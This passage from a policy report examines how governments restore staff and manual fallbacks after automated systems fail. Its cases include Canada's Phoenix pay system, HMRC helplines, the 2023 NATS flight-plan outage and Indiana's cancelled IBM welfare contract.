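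Officials put more of the blame on the cut. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *New incentives available for compensation advisors supporting Phoenix* (2017), the government argued that keeping the experienced advisers could have avoided the shortage of capacity. To attract and retain advisers, it offered them C$4,000 each and double pay for overtime. But this government had taken office after most of the cuts and had negotiated the package with the advisers' union, so both the government and the union had reason to emphasise the lost staff. Goss Gilroy Inc., which consulted people in 39 departments and agencies for its review, concluded that the main mistake was underestimating how complex the project was. It also advised keeping the necessary staff and expertise until a transformation is complete, and not expecting savings until well afterwards. Public Services and Procurement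 Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* summarises the review and lists having "reduced capacity too early" among the project's failings.

The Phoenix queue peaked in January 2018 at more than 600,000 transactions. By 25 March 2026 it had fallen to 206,000, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026). Of these, 74,000 were within the normal processing time, but 92,000 were more than a year old. In 2023 the department had set a target of having none that old by March 2026. In the four weeks to 25 March, ten years after Phoenix went live, staff processed 79,000 transactions by hand, about three-quarters of the total, and automation handled 25,000.

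The department's figures may understate the delay. The department counted 186,000 late transactions as of 24 September 2025. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) reports 233,653 as of 30 September, affecting 133,619 employees. The auditors' count is higher because it includes transactions that the department leaves out. About 7% were more than six years old.

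By November 2022 the government had committed C$2.19 billion to getting people paid correctly, on top of the C$309 million it first invested, according to the Government of Canada's *Human resources and pay* (2022). The C$2.19 billion equals about 31 years of the expected savings. The government now plans to replace Phoenix with a system called Dayforce, at a preliminary estimated cost of more than C$4.2 billion. The first three organisations are due to switch in 2027–28 and the rest by the end of March 2031.

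The training lag explains only part of the period since 2012, because recruits hired in 2017 had learned the job long before 2026. Inexperience helped the queue to form, and faulty software, late paperwork and complicated pay rules helped it to persist. An agency that dismissed adjudicators might face a longer training lag than Canada did, because a new adjudicator may never hear about a claim wrongly refused. A new pay adviser's mistakes come to light fairly soon, since public servants usually notice when their pay is wrong.

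### Calling back the people who left

The benefits office might not need recruits if it could recall the adjudicators it dismissed. They know the rules and have decided thousands of claims, so even if their skills have faded, they should need less training than beginners. Some private employers have recalled workers quickly.

The people most likely to return are probably those who retired early or have not found steady work. Those who have found better jobs or moved away have less reason to come back, especially to an employer that dismissed them, so the number available shrinks with time. Suppose 200 of the 400 would return immediately after the cut, and this number halves each year. When the court orders the software off two years later, only 50 are left. If those 50 go back to deciding claims, the office recovers in seven years instead of eight. If it had recalled all 200 right after the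 cut, before anyone else left, it could have recovered in six.

The returning adjudicators would help more as teachers. Fifty of them could supervise an extra 200 recruits in the first year without taking anyone else away from claims. If they stayed for the two years of training, the office would have 1,000 trained adjudicators in five years, not counting those 50.

Canada reportedly rehired some of its former pay advisers, although the auditors' figures do not separate them from people new to the work. Opening offices around the country probably helped, since advisers who had refused to move to Miramichi could work closer to home. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Strengthening HR-to-Pay* reports that one department recruited more than 50 people for a pay office in Winnipeg and hired ten advisers of its own, with ten more to come.

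Canada also borrowed advisers from departments that still had them. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Transport Canada strengthening HR-to-pay contribution* describes how the transport department encouraged all its advisers to consider helping an office in Gatineau with the backlog. Borrowing experienced people is quicker than training new ones, but it leaves the lending department with fewer for its own work. It would also have been impossible if every department had cut its advisers at the same time.

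## Why the money for the old posts is no longer there

The benefits office has to pay any adjudicators it adds, whether it trains recruits, recalls former adjudicators or borrows them from another employer. Its budget now covers only the 600 adjudicators it kept.

### How a saving lowers the baseline

Finance ministries rarely build an agency's budget from scratch each year. They start from a baseline, usually the spending already approved, adjust it for prices and earlier decisions, and then argue about changes.

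| Stage | Adjudicators | Yearly cost | How the ministry records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1,000 | $90 million | The baseline |
| The office cuts 400 posts | 600 | $54 million | A saving of $36 million |
| The next budget | 600 | $54 million | No change |
| The office asks for the posts back | 1,000 | $90 million | New spending of $36 million |

Restoring the posts would return the office to its original staff and costs. But the ministry sees an agency asking for two-thirds more money, and compares the request with every other proposal for new spending that year.

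The government has put the $36 million a year to other uses. It may have hired nurses, cut a tax or reduced the deficit. To restore the funding, ministers would have to borrow, raise a tax or take money from a service that has its own defenders.

Governments often commit such savings years ahead. New Zealand, which is shrinking its public service, has already counted $2 billion from "future baseline reductions" in its 2026 budget, according to its government's *Public service transformation* (2026). Australia built expected savings from Robodebt into its budgets. If a system fails after that, restoring the staff also leaves a gap in the government's budget plans.

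The training lag makes the request harder to defend because the ministry would at first pay more for fewer decisions, whether the office hires all 400 recruits at once or in stages. Hiring them all at once and training them for two years would cost $72 million before any of them was fully trained. The office saved the same amount while the software was running, but it did not get to keep the money. Hiring 150 recruits a year would cost less at first, $40.5 million over the same two years.

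### Rules that hold spending and staffing down

Some governments also have rules that repeatedly lower the baseline. Since 1987–88, Australia has cut most agencies' running costs every year through an "efficiency dividend". According to Hamilton's *Efficiency dividend*, the rate has usually been 1% or 1.25%, with a peak of 4% in 2012–13. The government applies the dividend while preparing the budget, but does not always state it in the budget. An agency can therefore lose posts without any specific decision that someone could later propose to reverse.

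Temporary increases in the rate can last longer than planned. The government set the rate at 2.5% for 2015–16 and intended to return it to 1% in 2017–18. A year later, it decided to keep the rate at 2.5% through 2017–18 and then lower it to 2%, according to Hamilton's *Efficiency measures and targeted savings*.

Inflation can add to the effect. A committee of the Parliament of Australia noted that agencies' funding rose by 2% a year for inflation, while the cost of skilled staff, rent and supplies generally rose by 4%. If a dividend of 1.25% were also deducted, the imaginary office's budget would buy about 3% less each year. After two years it could afford about 37 fewer adjudicators than the 600 it kept, so it would need extra money for those 37 posts as well as for the ones it had cut.

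The Australian Department of Finance's *Exemptions from the annual ongoing efficiency dividend (ED)* lists the national broadcasters and some intelligence agencies as fully exempt. Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, is not on the list. Governments can still give an agency money for new policies, which may encourage it to present old work as new.

Australia's former staffing cap limited the number of employees rather than the money agencies could spend. The government introduced it in 2015 to keep the public service at or below its 2006 size, according to The Canberra Times' *Government keeps up pressure on public service staffing and pay*. The cap counted employees on an agency's own payroll but not workers supplied by outside companies. An agency with enough money for 400 adjudicators might therefore have been unable to employ them directly but able to hire them through a contractor.

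Many agencies used outside workers. In 2021–22 they had 144,300 public servants and the equivalent of 53,900 full-time external workers, according to the Australian Department of Finance (2023). The second figure overstates how many were doing public servants' jobs, because it includes outsourced services such as cleaning and security. It also comes from a government that was criticising its predecessor.

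The United States uses a formula to pay for state unemployment offices, including Michigan's fraud reviewers. The federal Department of Labor estimates how many claims, determinations and other items each state will handle, and multiplies them by the minutes each kind of item takes, using the hours states report having worked. If a state makes 60,000 determinations a year at an hour each, the formula gives 60,000 hours, or about 35 people working 1,700 hours a year. If software reduces the average to 15 minutes, the total falls to about nine people.

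Faster automated processing can therefore lower a state's later grants, though the state keeps the benefit until the new timings enter the formula. Its grant also depends on unemployment, the total Congress provides and what other states need, so the effect of automation alone is hard to isolate.

If the state then switches the software off, each determination takes an hour again, but the grant is still based on 15 minutes. The state can report the longer times only after paying people to work the extra hours. The formula should then reflect the higher cost, which an ordinary baseline would not do by itself.

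### Why restored staff are so often temporary

A government that cannot afford $36 million every year may still be able to find $36 million once, from an emergency reserve, money that another project did not spend, or a grant with an end date. None of these raises the baseline budget, so the finance ministry does not have to find the money again in later years. But because the money runs out, an agency cannot safely use it to promise permanent jobs.

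Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs shows how this affects people who process claims. Its staffing problem came from rising demand and the cap, not from automation. Compensation applications had doubled in recent years, and the cap led the department to rely more on temporary and contracted staff, according to The Canberra Times' *Veterans' Affairs to hire more APS staff as demand outstrips capacity*. Contractors came to make up 42% of its workforce and half of its claims processing team. The Canberra Times' *Veterans' Affairs head admits labour hire figures not sustainable* reports that the department's head called the 42% unsustainable.

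The government then raised the department's cap by 450. But most of the 447 new positions were temporary because the money was for only two years, according to The Canberra Times' *Hoax on veterans*. The department expected to clear its backlog in that time. If it was right, it would not need everyone afterwards, so temporary jobs made sense.

Two-year funding would work badly for the imaginary benefits office, because its recruits would finish training just as the money ran out. One-off funding is better suited to work that people can learn in weeks or months, or to rehiring people who already know the job.

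### The UK tax authority's repeated rescues

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, cut customer service staff because it expected online services and automation to reduce their work. These staff answer taxpayers' questions and correct tax records. Unlike adjudicators, most of them do not decide disputed cases.

In its 2010 funding settlement, HMRC agreed to cut the yearly cost of its personal tax operations by £193 million, or 24%, by 2014–15, while investing more in tackling tax evasion and avoidance. It expected automated messages and online services to remove more than 20 million calls a year, according to *The quality of service for personal taxpayers* (2016), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. Between March 2011 and March 2015, personal tax staff fell from about 25,800 to 14,900, while enforcement and compliance staff rose from about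 25,500 to 26,200.

Some of the automation worked. New processes left staff with three-quarters fewer discrepancies in tax records to examine. But in 2014–15 HMRC received 12 million more calls about taxes and tax credits than it had projected. Senior managers had realised by 2013 that demand would not fall as planned, and that December the board recorded that its next two budgets would harm customer service. HMRC hoped to cope by moving staff around. To stay within its budget, it released another 5,600 personal tax staff in 2014–15.

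HMRC's taxes helpline handled 81% of calls in 2013–14 but only 71% the following year. By October 2015, average waits had reached 34 minutes. HMRC had moved people from correcting tax records to answering phones, and unresolved discrepancies had risen from 2.4 million to 4.6 million in a year. The National Audit Office estimated that for every £1 HMRC saved on calls between 2012–13 and 2015–16, callers lost about £4 in time and call charges, which HMRC's budget did not have to cover.

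HMRC recruited 2,400 people in the summer of 2015. They started on the tax credit lines and joined the taxes helpline in November. From December, HMRC handled at least 80% of calls in nearly every week. It had cut 10,800 posts and restored the service by replacing fewer than a quarter of them, with help from staff moved from elsewhere.

But HMRC's plans listed the recruits as "contingency for unexpected demand", separate from its permanent core staff. This contingency would shrink from 2,400 people to 1,200 after one year, then to 450 and eventually 200. Core personal tax staff would fall from about 13,900 to 8,900 by 2020–21. The March 2016 budget provided another £71 million to improve services, but only for two years.

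HMRC later went through a similar cycle. In 2021 it agreed to save £75 million a year in customer service by 2024–25. After inflation rose, the government looked for further savings but wanted to protect tax compliance work, so HMRC doubled the customer service target to £149 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024).

In 2023–24 HMRC spent an extra £36 million on temporary customer service staff, who numbered about 1,000 on average over the year. The Treasury provided £16 million, and HMRC took the other £20 million from its budget for transforming its services. The savings target did not change. By April 2024 HMRC had made at most £33 million of savings that would continue, so it still had to find at least £116 million in 2024–25. It planned to cut frontline customer service staff by 14% in one year, from about 18,200 to 15,600.

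Poor service was also creating work. HMRC estimated that 72% of calls in 2023–24 came from its own failures and delays, customers checking on progress, or customers' mistakes. In January 2024 it calculated that to meet its targets it would need 4,150 more staff than its budget allowed, unless it made further efficiencies or changed its services. In March it announced that it would close or restrict several helplines, but it abandoned the plan a day later after criticism from tax advisers and others.

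The Treasury announced £51 million for HMRC's helplines within hours of the watchdog's report in May (Williams, 2024, *HMRC gets £51m to improve helplines*). This was less than half of the £116 million HMRC had to save that year.

Service has since improved. HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) records that advisers answered 85.1% of callers who wanted to speak to one, meeting the target for the first time since 2017–18. Average waits fell from more than 18 minutes to under 13. HMRC credits both better online services and additional funding for advisers, so the figures do not show how much of the improvement came from the extra staff.

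Part of the additional capacity is still temporary. According to Parallel Parliament's *Revenue and Customs* (2026), a Treasury minister in April 2026 described staff from outside companies as extra capacity for 2025–26 and said later staffing would be decided through normal business planning and spending reviews. Parallel Parliament also records that in May the companies were providing the equivalent of about 500 full-time staff under a trial of roughly 18 months. HMRC as a whole has committed to £1.02 billion of efficiencies by 2028–29. But its funding settlement now includes a plan to meet the telephone standard every year until 2029–30, which gives HMRC a reason to ask for enough advisers.

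### Whether governments find the money anyway

HMRC was able to hire in 2015, and the Treasury found money in 2023 and 2024, despite the baseline. Canada found billions to deal with failures in its Phoenix pay system. Once a failure becomes a scandal, a government can usually find far more than the old posts cost.

Governments can also abolish the rules that keep staffing down. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Reliance on consultants by the Australian government*, the Senate Finance and Public Administration References Committee concluded in *APS Inc* (2021) that Australia's staffing cap had made the public service rely too heavily on contractors. The committee, which had an opposition chair, recommended abolishing the cap. The government elected in 2022 has created more than 11,800 public service roles to replace outsourced work, according to the Australian Government's *Staffing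 of agencies*.

Those roles were easier to fund than the imaginary office's 400 posts would be, because agencies were already paying outside workers and could move that money from contracts to salaries. The Australian Department of Finance's *Report on the 2023-24 Audit of Employment* (2025) counts lower spending on external labour towards $5.3 billion of savings. An office that replaced its adjudicators with cheap software would have no similar sum to move into salaries.

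The evidence suggests that a lower budget baseline delays the restoration of posts and makes it less permanent, but seldom prevents it. At HMRC, new recruits reached the taxes helpline 23 months after the board's warning. Money was not the only cause of the delay, since managers also thought they could cope by moving staff around. But HMRC kept cutting staff during that time to meet a budget that it expected would damage the service.

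The delay may be longer when the damage is less visible. HMRC knew every week how long callers were waiting, and callers experienced the waits themselves. A benefits office may not know how many claims it has wrongly refused, so it has less evidence to show a finance ministry until a court or a journalist exposes the errors.

Ministries may also prefer staff who bring in money. HMRC is adding 5,500 compliance officers by 2030 and 1,200 people to collect tax debts. It expects its investments in debt collection to bring in more than £12 billion by the end of 2030–31, so those posts can bring in more than they cost. An adjudicator who cancels wrongful fraud debts costs $90,000 a year and also reduces the government's expected income. Restoring that post looks like a loss unless the ministry counts the refunds, compensation and legal costs that the adjudicator might prevent.

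## Manual procedures that stop working once unused

Even if the finance ministry restores the benefits office's funding and the 600 adjudicators can still judge a claim well, they will also need up-to-date instructions, a file to read and the legal power to sign a decision on the morning after the court's order. The manual fallback consists of these three things and enough staff.

### What a manual fallback consists of

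A manual fallback needs written procedures, forms, access to evidence, case records that people can read, legal authority to decide, and enough staff to handle the volume of cases. Each of these can lapse without anyone deciding to abolish it, as in the imaginary office.

Before automation, the staff manual explains how to work out a claimant's average wage. After automation, the policy team enters each change in the law into the software but stops updating the manual, which nobody opens any more. Two years later, the manual's method gives wrong answers because it doesn't reflect those changes.

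**Forms.** The old paper form asked claimants to describe why they had left their last job. The website that replaced it lists five reasons to choose from, because the software can't use a description. An adjudicator deciding whether somebody resigned for good cause now has to write to the claimant to ask why they left.

The software collects wage records directly from the tax authority. Adjudicators used to look them up through their own accounts, but the office let most of the accounts expire to save on licences.

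The software stores its reasoning as codes and scores, so adjudicators who reopen a case can see the result but not the facts behind it. The same problem arose with older decisions in Michigan. If the supplier holds the records, adjudicators may not be able to see even the result.

Staff can lose the legal authority to decide claims. For example, a director delegates this power to officials of a certain grade. A reorganisation later abolishes the grade, and nobody issues a new delegation because the software is making the decisions.

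**People.** Once the software decides ordinary claims, managers plan staffing around the exceptions.

The scarcest resource limits how many claims an office can process properly. If only 100 of an office's 600 adjudicators still have accounts for searching wage records, and each account allows 60 searches a week, the office can check wages for 6,000 claims a week. The 600 adjudicators could decide 12,000 claims in that time, but they would have no wage records for half of them, and hiring more adjudicators would not help.

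A lapsed fallback can look like skill atrophy, since in both cases experienced people fail to decide claims. The office can tell them apart by giving its current files, forms and manual to skilled adjudicators from an agency that still works by hand under the same law. If they can't decide the claims either, the fallback has lapsed. If they can, the office's own adjudicators have lost the skill or never had it. The office needs to know which problem it has, because training won't supply facts missing from a file, and a better manual won't help people who can't judge which of two witnesses to believe.

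The Finnish accountants who lost their specialised software had both problems, although they could still read their old client records.

### The UK flight-plan failure of 2023

Public measurements of the difference in the volume of work handled by an automated system and its manual fallback are rare, but one comes from air traffic control. Airlines file a plan for each flight, giving the aircraft type, speed and route. NATS (En Route) Plc (NERL), which manages air traffic over the UK, uses software to extract the UK part of each route and pass it to controllers.

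On 28 August 2023, the NATS flight planning software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that included the code DVL, for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software mistook it for Deauville in France, which has the same code, and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. The system shut down to avoid sending controllers corrupt data. The backup system took over, received the same plan and shut down as well. The sequence took about 20 seconds, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which the UK's Civil Aviation Authority commissioned from an outside panel.

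At busy times, the software typically processed 700 to 800 flight plans an hour, while staff could process about 60 by hand. NERL's control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for manual entry. Its Prestwick centre also had terminals, but staff there had learned to make only minor edits. NERL normally used manual entry to correct the few plans the software rejected, and had provided terminals and training for that purpose.

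Controllers had four hours of stored flight data, but it became less accurate as aircraft changed speed and route. Staff therefore used most of their manual capacity to update the data for flights already in the air. To keep the number of aircraft manageable, NERL and Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, restricted departures. They allowed 360 flights an hour through UK airspace from 11:00, 60 from 12:20 and 30 from 13:00. They began to ease the limits at 15:24, after engineers had repaired the system, and had lifted them all by 18:03.

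Seven hours of restrictions affected more than 700,000 passengers and others. The disruption often lasted several days because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. About 300,000 people had their flights cancelled, 95,000 waited more than three hours and another 300,000 had shorter delays, according to Aviation News Online's *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report*. The panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million, of which airlines bore about £65 million.

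NERL had a fallback that kept people safe, and the panel heard of no safety incident that resulted directly from the failure. But the fallback could handle less than a tenth of normal traffic because, in the panel's account, NERL had sized it for correcting errors. This limit did not result from a staffing cut made for automation, so the case cannot show how much capacity such a cut removes. It does show that an organisation can have trained people, working terminals and a practised procedure, and still have far too little capacity to handle its normal traffic.

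NERL estimated that providing 80% of the software's capacity by hand would take about 200 additional staff, on duty around the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, and cost £10.75 million a year. The staff would have paid for themselves if such a failure happened once every seven to nine years and they prevented the entire loss. NERL also argued that so much manual entry would introduce more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk. It had a reason to stress these drawbacks, because it would have had to employ the staff, while airlines and passengers bore most of the cost of the failure. The panel nevertheless agreed that full manual cover was not justified on grounds of safety or cost, and asked NERL to look for smaller improvements.

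Claims at a benefits office can wait a few days, unlike an aircraft. The office may also lose its software permanently, rather than for an afternoon, if a court orders it shut down.

### What a withdrawn system leaves behind

Even a fallback with all six parts may reproduce the software's mistakes. Suppose the software marked some claimants as high risk, and staff had instructions to send them all to the fraud team. When the office switches the software off, the marks and the instructions remain, so adjudicators working entirely by hand continue to investigate the people the software marked.

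Frimpong calls such remnants "AI debris". The paper's six kinds include "data debris", records that still contain the system's classifications, and "procedural debris", workflows that still assume its outputs exist. Frimpong suggests that debris persists because people come to treat the system's thresholds as good practice, its outputs enter the official record as if they were facts, and officials may hold on to its reasoning to avoid blame for past decisions.

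The paper's two cases give this idea little support. Amazon's recruiting tool rated applicants from one to five stars and learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Recruiters looked at the ratings but did not rely on them alone, and Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting effect on their work is an inference. The paper uses the Dutch tax authority's algorithm, which treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud, to illustrate harm without redress, lost trust and unclear responsibility, rather than a category or workflow that outlived the software.

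The Finnish accounting firm is a better example, because its accountants kept using the old software's forms in their spreadsheets. The forms were useful because the software had been calculating correctly. An office that withdraws software because it made errors has more reason to search its files and manuals for what remains of it.

Frimpong proposes a checklist for doing so. The organisation would archive the system's outputs and decision logs, trace the system's labels through its data, compare its procedures from before and after the withdrawal, and assess whether staff can still do the task. The comparison is possible only if somebody kept the old procedures. Frimpong doubts that organisations will do this voluntarily, because it produces evidence that others could use against them, and expects it to work mainly where regulators or large customers insist on it.

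### Rules that require a fallback

Canada has had such a rule for federal departments that use automated systems to make or support decisions about people. Departments rate each system from level I (little or no impact) to level IV (very high impact). Early versions of the rule required contingency plans and backup systems, depending on the level, according to the law firm Osler's summary, *Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. In 2022, officials at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets government-wide policy, proposed rewording this duty to match the government's security policy.

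The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments to establish "system recovery strategies, business continuity plans, and other relevant security controls" in case an automated system became unavailable. It exempted systems rated low on its impact scale, so one impact assessment published by the Government of Canada lists "None" under continuity.

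A plan to restart the software counts as a recovery strategy, so a department could meet this requirement without keeping anyone who could do the work. The Directive did not specify a minimum number of cases that people should be able to decide by hand, or how soon they should be able to do so. It also set no test of its own, though it referred departments to a separate directive on security management.

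In autumn 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed deleting the duty to prepare for working without the automated system. Its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) describes the duty as redundant because the government's general security policy already covered continuity, and the draft in its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) omits it. If the general policy is well enforced, little would change. But a department that read only the rules on automated decisions would no longer see that it had to prepare.

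The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025. The summary of changes in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* mentions greater consistency with other policies but not continuity, so it is unclear whether the deletion went ahead. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for applying US guidance on AI risk in Canada.

Other provisions would help to preserve parts of a fallback. The 2023 Directive required a person to make the final decision in higher-impact cases, so people keep the legal authority to decide them. It also required departments to document the system's decisions, and the draft added the assessments behind them. These records would make it easier for an adjudicator to reopen a file. The training requirements help less, because neither version required anyone to practise deciding cases without the system.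 The 2023 version covered how to review, explain and oversee the system, and the draft covered how to use and maintain it.

Departments did not have to report to the Secretariat on whether they complied with the 2023 version. The 2024 review proposed that, before a system went into use, a senior official in the department approve and submit a summary of how it met the requirements. The Secretariat would publish an overview each year. The summary would be the department's own declaration, with no inspection. A check two years later would reveal more, because a fallback is strongest before the system goes into use, while the staff who do the work by hand are still there.

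US federal guidance is narrower. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers AI with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It required agencies, where practicable, to provide an appropriate fail-safe to minimise the risk of significant harm. A fail-safe might simply stop the system, as NERL's software did when it shut down. Agencies had to test the AI before using it, but they did not have to test whether people could take over the work.

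Tests can reveal weaknesses that are not apparent in a written plan. During the 2023 failure, NERL tried to brief airlines and airports by conference call, but the system could not handle the number of callers. The CAA panel concluded that realistic testing should have exposed this beforehand, and recommended that the aviation sector rehearse major incidents regularly. Plans also go out of date. NERL said that frequent upgrades made it "effectively impossible" to keep an up-to-date map of how its systems fitted together. It classed this as a minor finding, but the panel considered it major. According to the CAA's *Addendum* (2026), by June 2026 the industry and its regulators had completed all 34 of the review's recommendations or made them part of their continuing work.

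### Whether a second automated system would be better

For a power cut or a broken machine, a second automated system is a much better backup than people at seven terminals. People can process 60 flight plans an hour and software 800. The software also needs no practice and isn't affected when staff resign. NERL's backup existed mainly to deal with faults of this kind, and it had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room.

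NERL's backup flight-plan system ran the same software on the same type of hardware as the primary, so one unusual flight plan stopped both. A backup with different software might have kept working. NERL uses different software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but told the panel that developing, integrating and checking a second version for flight plans would cost too much. Neither NERL nor its supplier knew of any air traffic organisation that had a second version.

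Backup software from a separate company would not protect the benefits office from every failure. Both programs will refuse valid claims if the office gives them the same mistaken reading of the law or the same faulty wage data. If a court rules that an official must consider each claimant's evidence, neither program can lawfully take over. Fallback staff might share the mistaken reading, but they can ask a claimant a question that nobody thought to put on the form.

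An office could use both a second system for technical breakdowns and people for the cases that cannot wait. NERL's staff did something similar on the day, picking out individual flights, particularly priority ones, that could safely leave despite the restrictions. If 3,000 of the benefits office's 20,000 weekly claims came from people with no other income, 150 adjudicators could decide those by hand at the old pace. The office would need a way to identify those claims without the software, and enough working accounts to check the claimants' wages.

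## Dependence on the company that runs the system

To decide the most urgent claims by hand, the benefits office has to find them in the queue, open the files and check the claimants' wages. If an outside company runs the software, the office may need that company's help with each of these steps. This dependence can delay human review even when the office has enough adjudicators and the money to pay them.

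### How an office comes to depend on its supplier

Suppose the software shows each claim on a screen with two buttons, one to accept its recommendation and one to refer the claimant for a fraud investigation. It recommends denying a claim, but an adjudicator reads the file and concludes that the claimant had good cause to leave the job. The adjudicator has the skill, time and legal authority to disagree, but cannot get the claimant paid, because neither button records that decision and the payment system takes instructions only from the software.

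If the supplier owns the code, only the supplier can add a third button. The office sends a request, and the supplier quotes a price and a date. Michigan also had trouble changing MiDAS. A workaround, such as having clerks enter paper decisions into the payment system, would take extra time. If it added half an hour to the two hours an adjudicator spends on each claim, the 600 adjudicators would decide 9,600 claims a week instead of 12,000.

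The office may own its case records and still be unable to read them. Even if the supplier hands over every record as a table of codes, an adjudicator cannot tell what "reason 47" means without the supplier's key. Scanned documents are also hard to use if only the supplier's software links them to the right claimant.

The contract can also make it expensive to stop using the system. If the office owes the supplier $10 million a year for another five years, it has to ask the finance ministry for $36 million a year to restore its adjudicators while still paying for software it no longer uses.

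The office's former adjudicators may now work for the supplier. They have probably kept in practice, which makes them more useful than people who left the trade. But the office cannot assign them claims, the law may bar a company's employees from signing determinations, and the contract may forbid the office to hire them back.

None of this matters much while the supplier is reasonably priced and as willing to help as the Finnish accounting firm's was.

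### Indiana moves its caseworkers to a contractor

Indiana's contract with IBM is unusually well documented because the two sides spent ten years in court over it. Governor Mitch Daniels, elected in 2004, described the state's welfare system as the worst in America, with high error rates and widespread fraud. According to the Indiana Supreme Court's ruling in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (David, 2016), the state wanted people to apply online or by telephone instead of meeting a caseworker at a county office. Staff in central offices would process applications from anywhere in the state. Indiana took the model from Texas.

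On 27 December 2006, Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM, which led a group of companies. The Indiana Governor's Office (2006) had promised that everyone who determined eligibility would have a job with the state or the contractor, and that state employees would still make the determinations.

About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to the IBM side, according to Government Technology. Most of the old posts changed employer instead of disappearing, so the case is better evidence of vendor dependence than of staffing cuts. The Indianapolis Business Journal reports that the caseworkers went to the subcontractor ACS in March 2007, and that others had been leaving since 2005 because they expected the governor to outsource their work. Under the plan, contractors would collect rent receipts, medical records and other data and recommend a decision to a state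 employee, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Outsourcing plan for Indiana's welfare system begins with state workers' switch* (2007).

The new system opened in 12 counties in October 2007 and reached 59 of the state's 92 by May 2008. Problems appeared immediately. Vaidik (2014), an earlier ruling by the state's Court of Appeals in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*, quotes an email in which the head of the welfare agency complained of "tens of thousands of calls unanswered". The system also divided each application into tasks for different workers, so no caseworker handled the whole case.

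By March 2009 the agency had a list of 36 complaints, including long waits, high staff turnover and scanned documents filed under the wrong category. Misfiled documents undermine human review, because even an official with full authority to decide a claim cannot consider a payslip that is missing from the file. In July federal officials found that Indiana was breaking the rules for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They had received reports that people were wrongly losing coverage and that the state was refusing benefits without properly explaining the right to appeal.

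IBM consistently met 19 of the 24 performance measures but kept missing those for timeliness. The state estimated that at least 80,000 of about a million applications were late over 12 months. Some of the delay had other causes. Unemployment more than doubled during the recession, floods in 2008 brought tens of thousands of emergency food stamp applications, and the state expanded IBM's work 11 times. The higher courts did not accept these as excuses because the contract had let IBM ask for changes. Still, these other causes make it harder to say how much of the delay came from the design.

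*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) uses the gradual rollout across counties to help separate the system's effects from the recession's. After a year, enrolment had fallen by 15% in food stamps, 24% in cash assistance and 4% in Medicaid. Among existing recipients, needier people were more likely to drop out.

### Ending the contract and bringing caseworkers back

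Before the cancellation, a critic told the Indianapolis Business Journal that the contract had become "too-big-to-fail", because the companies now ran the system and the state could not simply order their employees to work for the state again.

In September 2009 the state decided on a "hybrid" system that would keep online applications and electronic files but move eligibility decisions back to county offices, where people could meet the staff handling their case. The state asked IBM to build it but could not afford IBM's price. On 15 October it gave notice that it would end the contract on 14 December.

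The first ten counties switched to the hybrid in January 2010, within weeks of IBM's departure. Three regions with 37 counties had it by the end of September, according to the Indiana FSSA (2010), the state's welfare agency. The Indianapolis Business Journal's later report, *More Indiana welfare requests being submitted online*, says that 20 counties were still waiting and that Indianapolis would switch the following February. The last stage therefore came in 2012 at the earliest, more than two years after the contract ended. Dependence on IBM was only one reason for the slow pace. The federal food stamp agency wanted two months of data before it approved each expansion, and the hybrid also went to counties that had never used IBM's system.

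Many of the caseworkers who returned to the county offices did not return to the state's payroll. The state replaced IBM as project manager but kept most of the subcontractors, including ACS, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana to launch 'hybrid' welfare system*. Around Fort Wayne's *FSSA releases details of new eligibility system* describes teams in which state caseworkers and contractor staff shared cases and newer workers were paired with experienced ones. Much of the extra county staff came from the central offices. A bill in the Indiana General Assembly, *SB0595* (2011), would have required caseworkers to be state employees.

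The agency's head told legislators that the share of new applications in the backlog had fallen by at least 83% in the first two regions, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana welfare chief says hybrid system succeeding*. She had reason to praise the hybrid system because she had chosen it. Legislators replied that many problems remained. But Wu and Meyer found that much of the fall in Medicaid enrolment persisted after the state abandoned IBM's system.

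### Ten years in court

In May 2010 the state sued IBM for more than $170 million, and IBM sued the state for about $52 million. After a six-week trial in 2012, a judge ruled that IBM had not seriously broken the contract and awarded the company about $62.7 million. In 2014 the Court of Appeals reversed the ruling on the breach.

The Indiana Supreme Court agreed in 2016 that IBM's many failures together amounted to a material breach, one serious enough to justify ending the contract. IBM argued that the real problem was the state's plan to end face-to-face meetings. Governor Daniels had said something similar when he cancelled the contract, blaming a "flawed concept" rather than a lack of effort or resources. The court held that the state's motives for cancelling the contract were irrelevant. But it also upheld payments to IBM of $40 million for subcontracts the state had taken over and $9.5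 million for equipment it had kept.

In 2017 a new trial judge awarded the state $128 million. After subtracting what the state owed, IBM had to pay about $78.2 million. The Supreme Court upheld that result in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (David, 2019). The state then asked for another $4.3 million in interest. Altice (2020) rejected the request in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* in December 2020, 11 years after the contract ended.

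### What leaving IBM cost

The rulings contain a fairly detailed bill for Indiana's exit.

| Cost to the state | Amount | Did the courts make IBM pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over seven subcontracts | $40 million | No |
| IBM equipment the state kept | $9.5 million | No |
| IBM's help with the handover | $4.4 million | No |
| Higher payments to subcontractors | $103 million | Yes, up to a cap |
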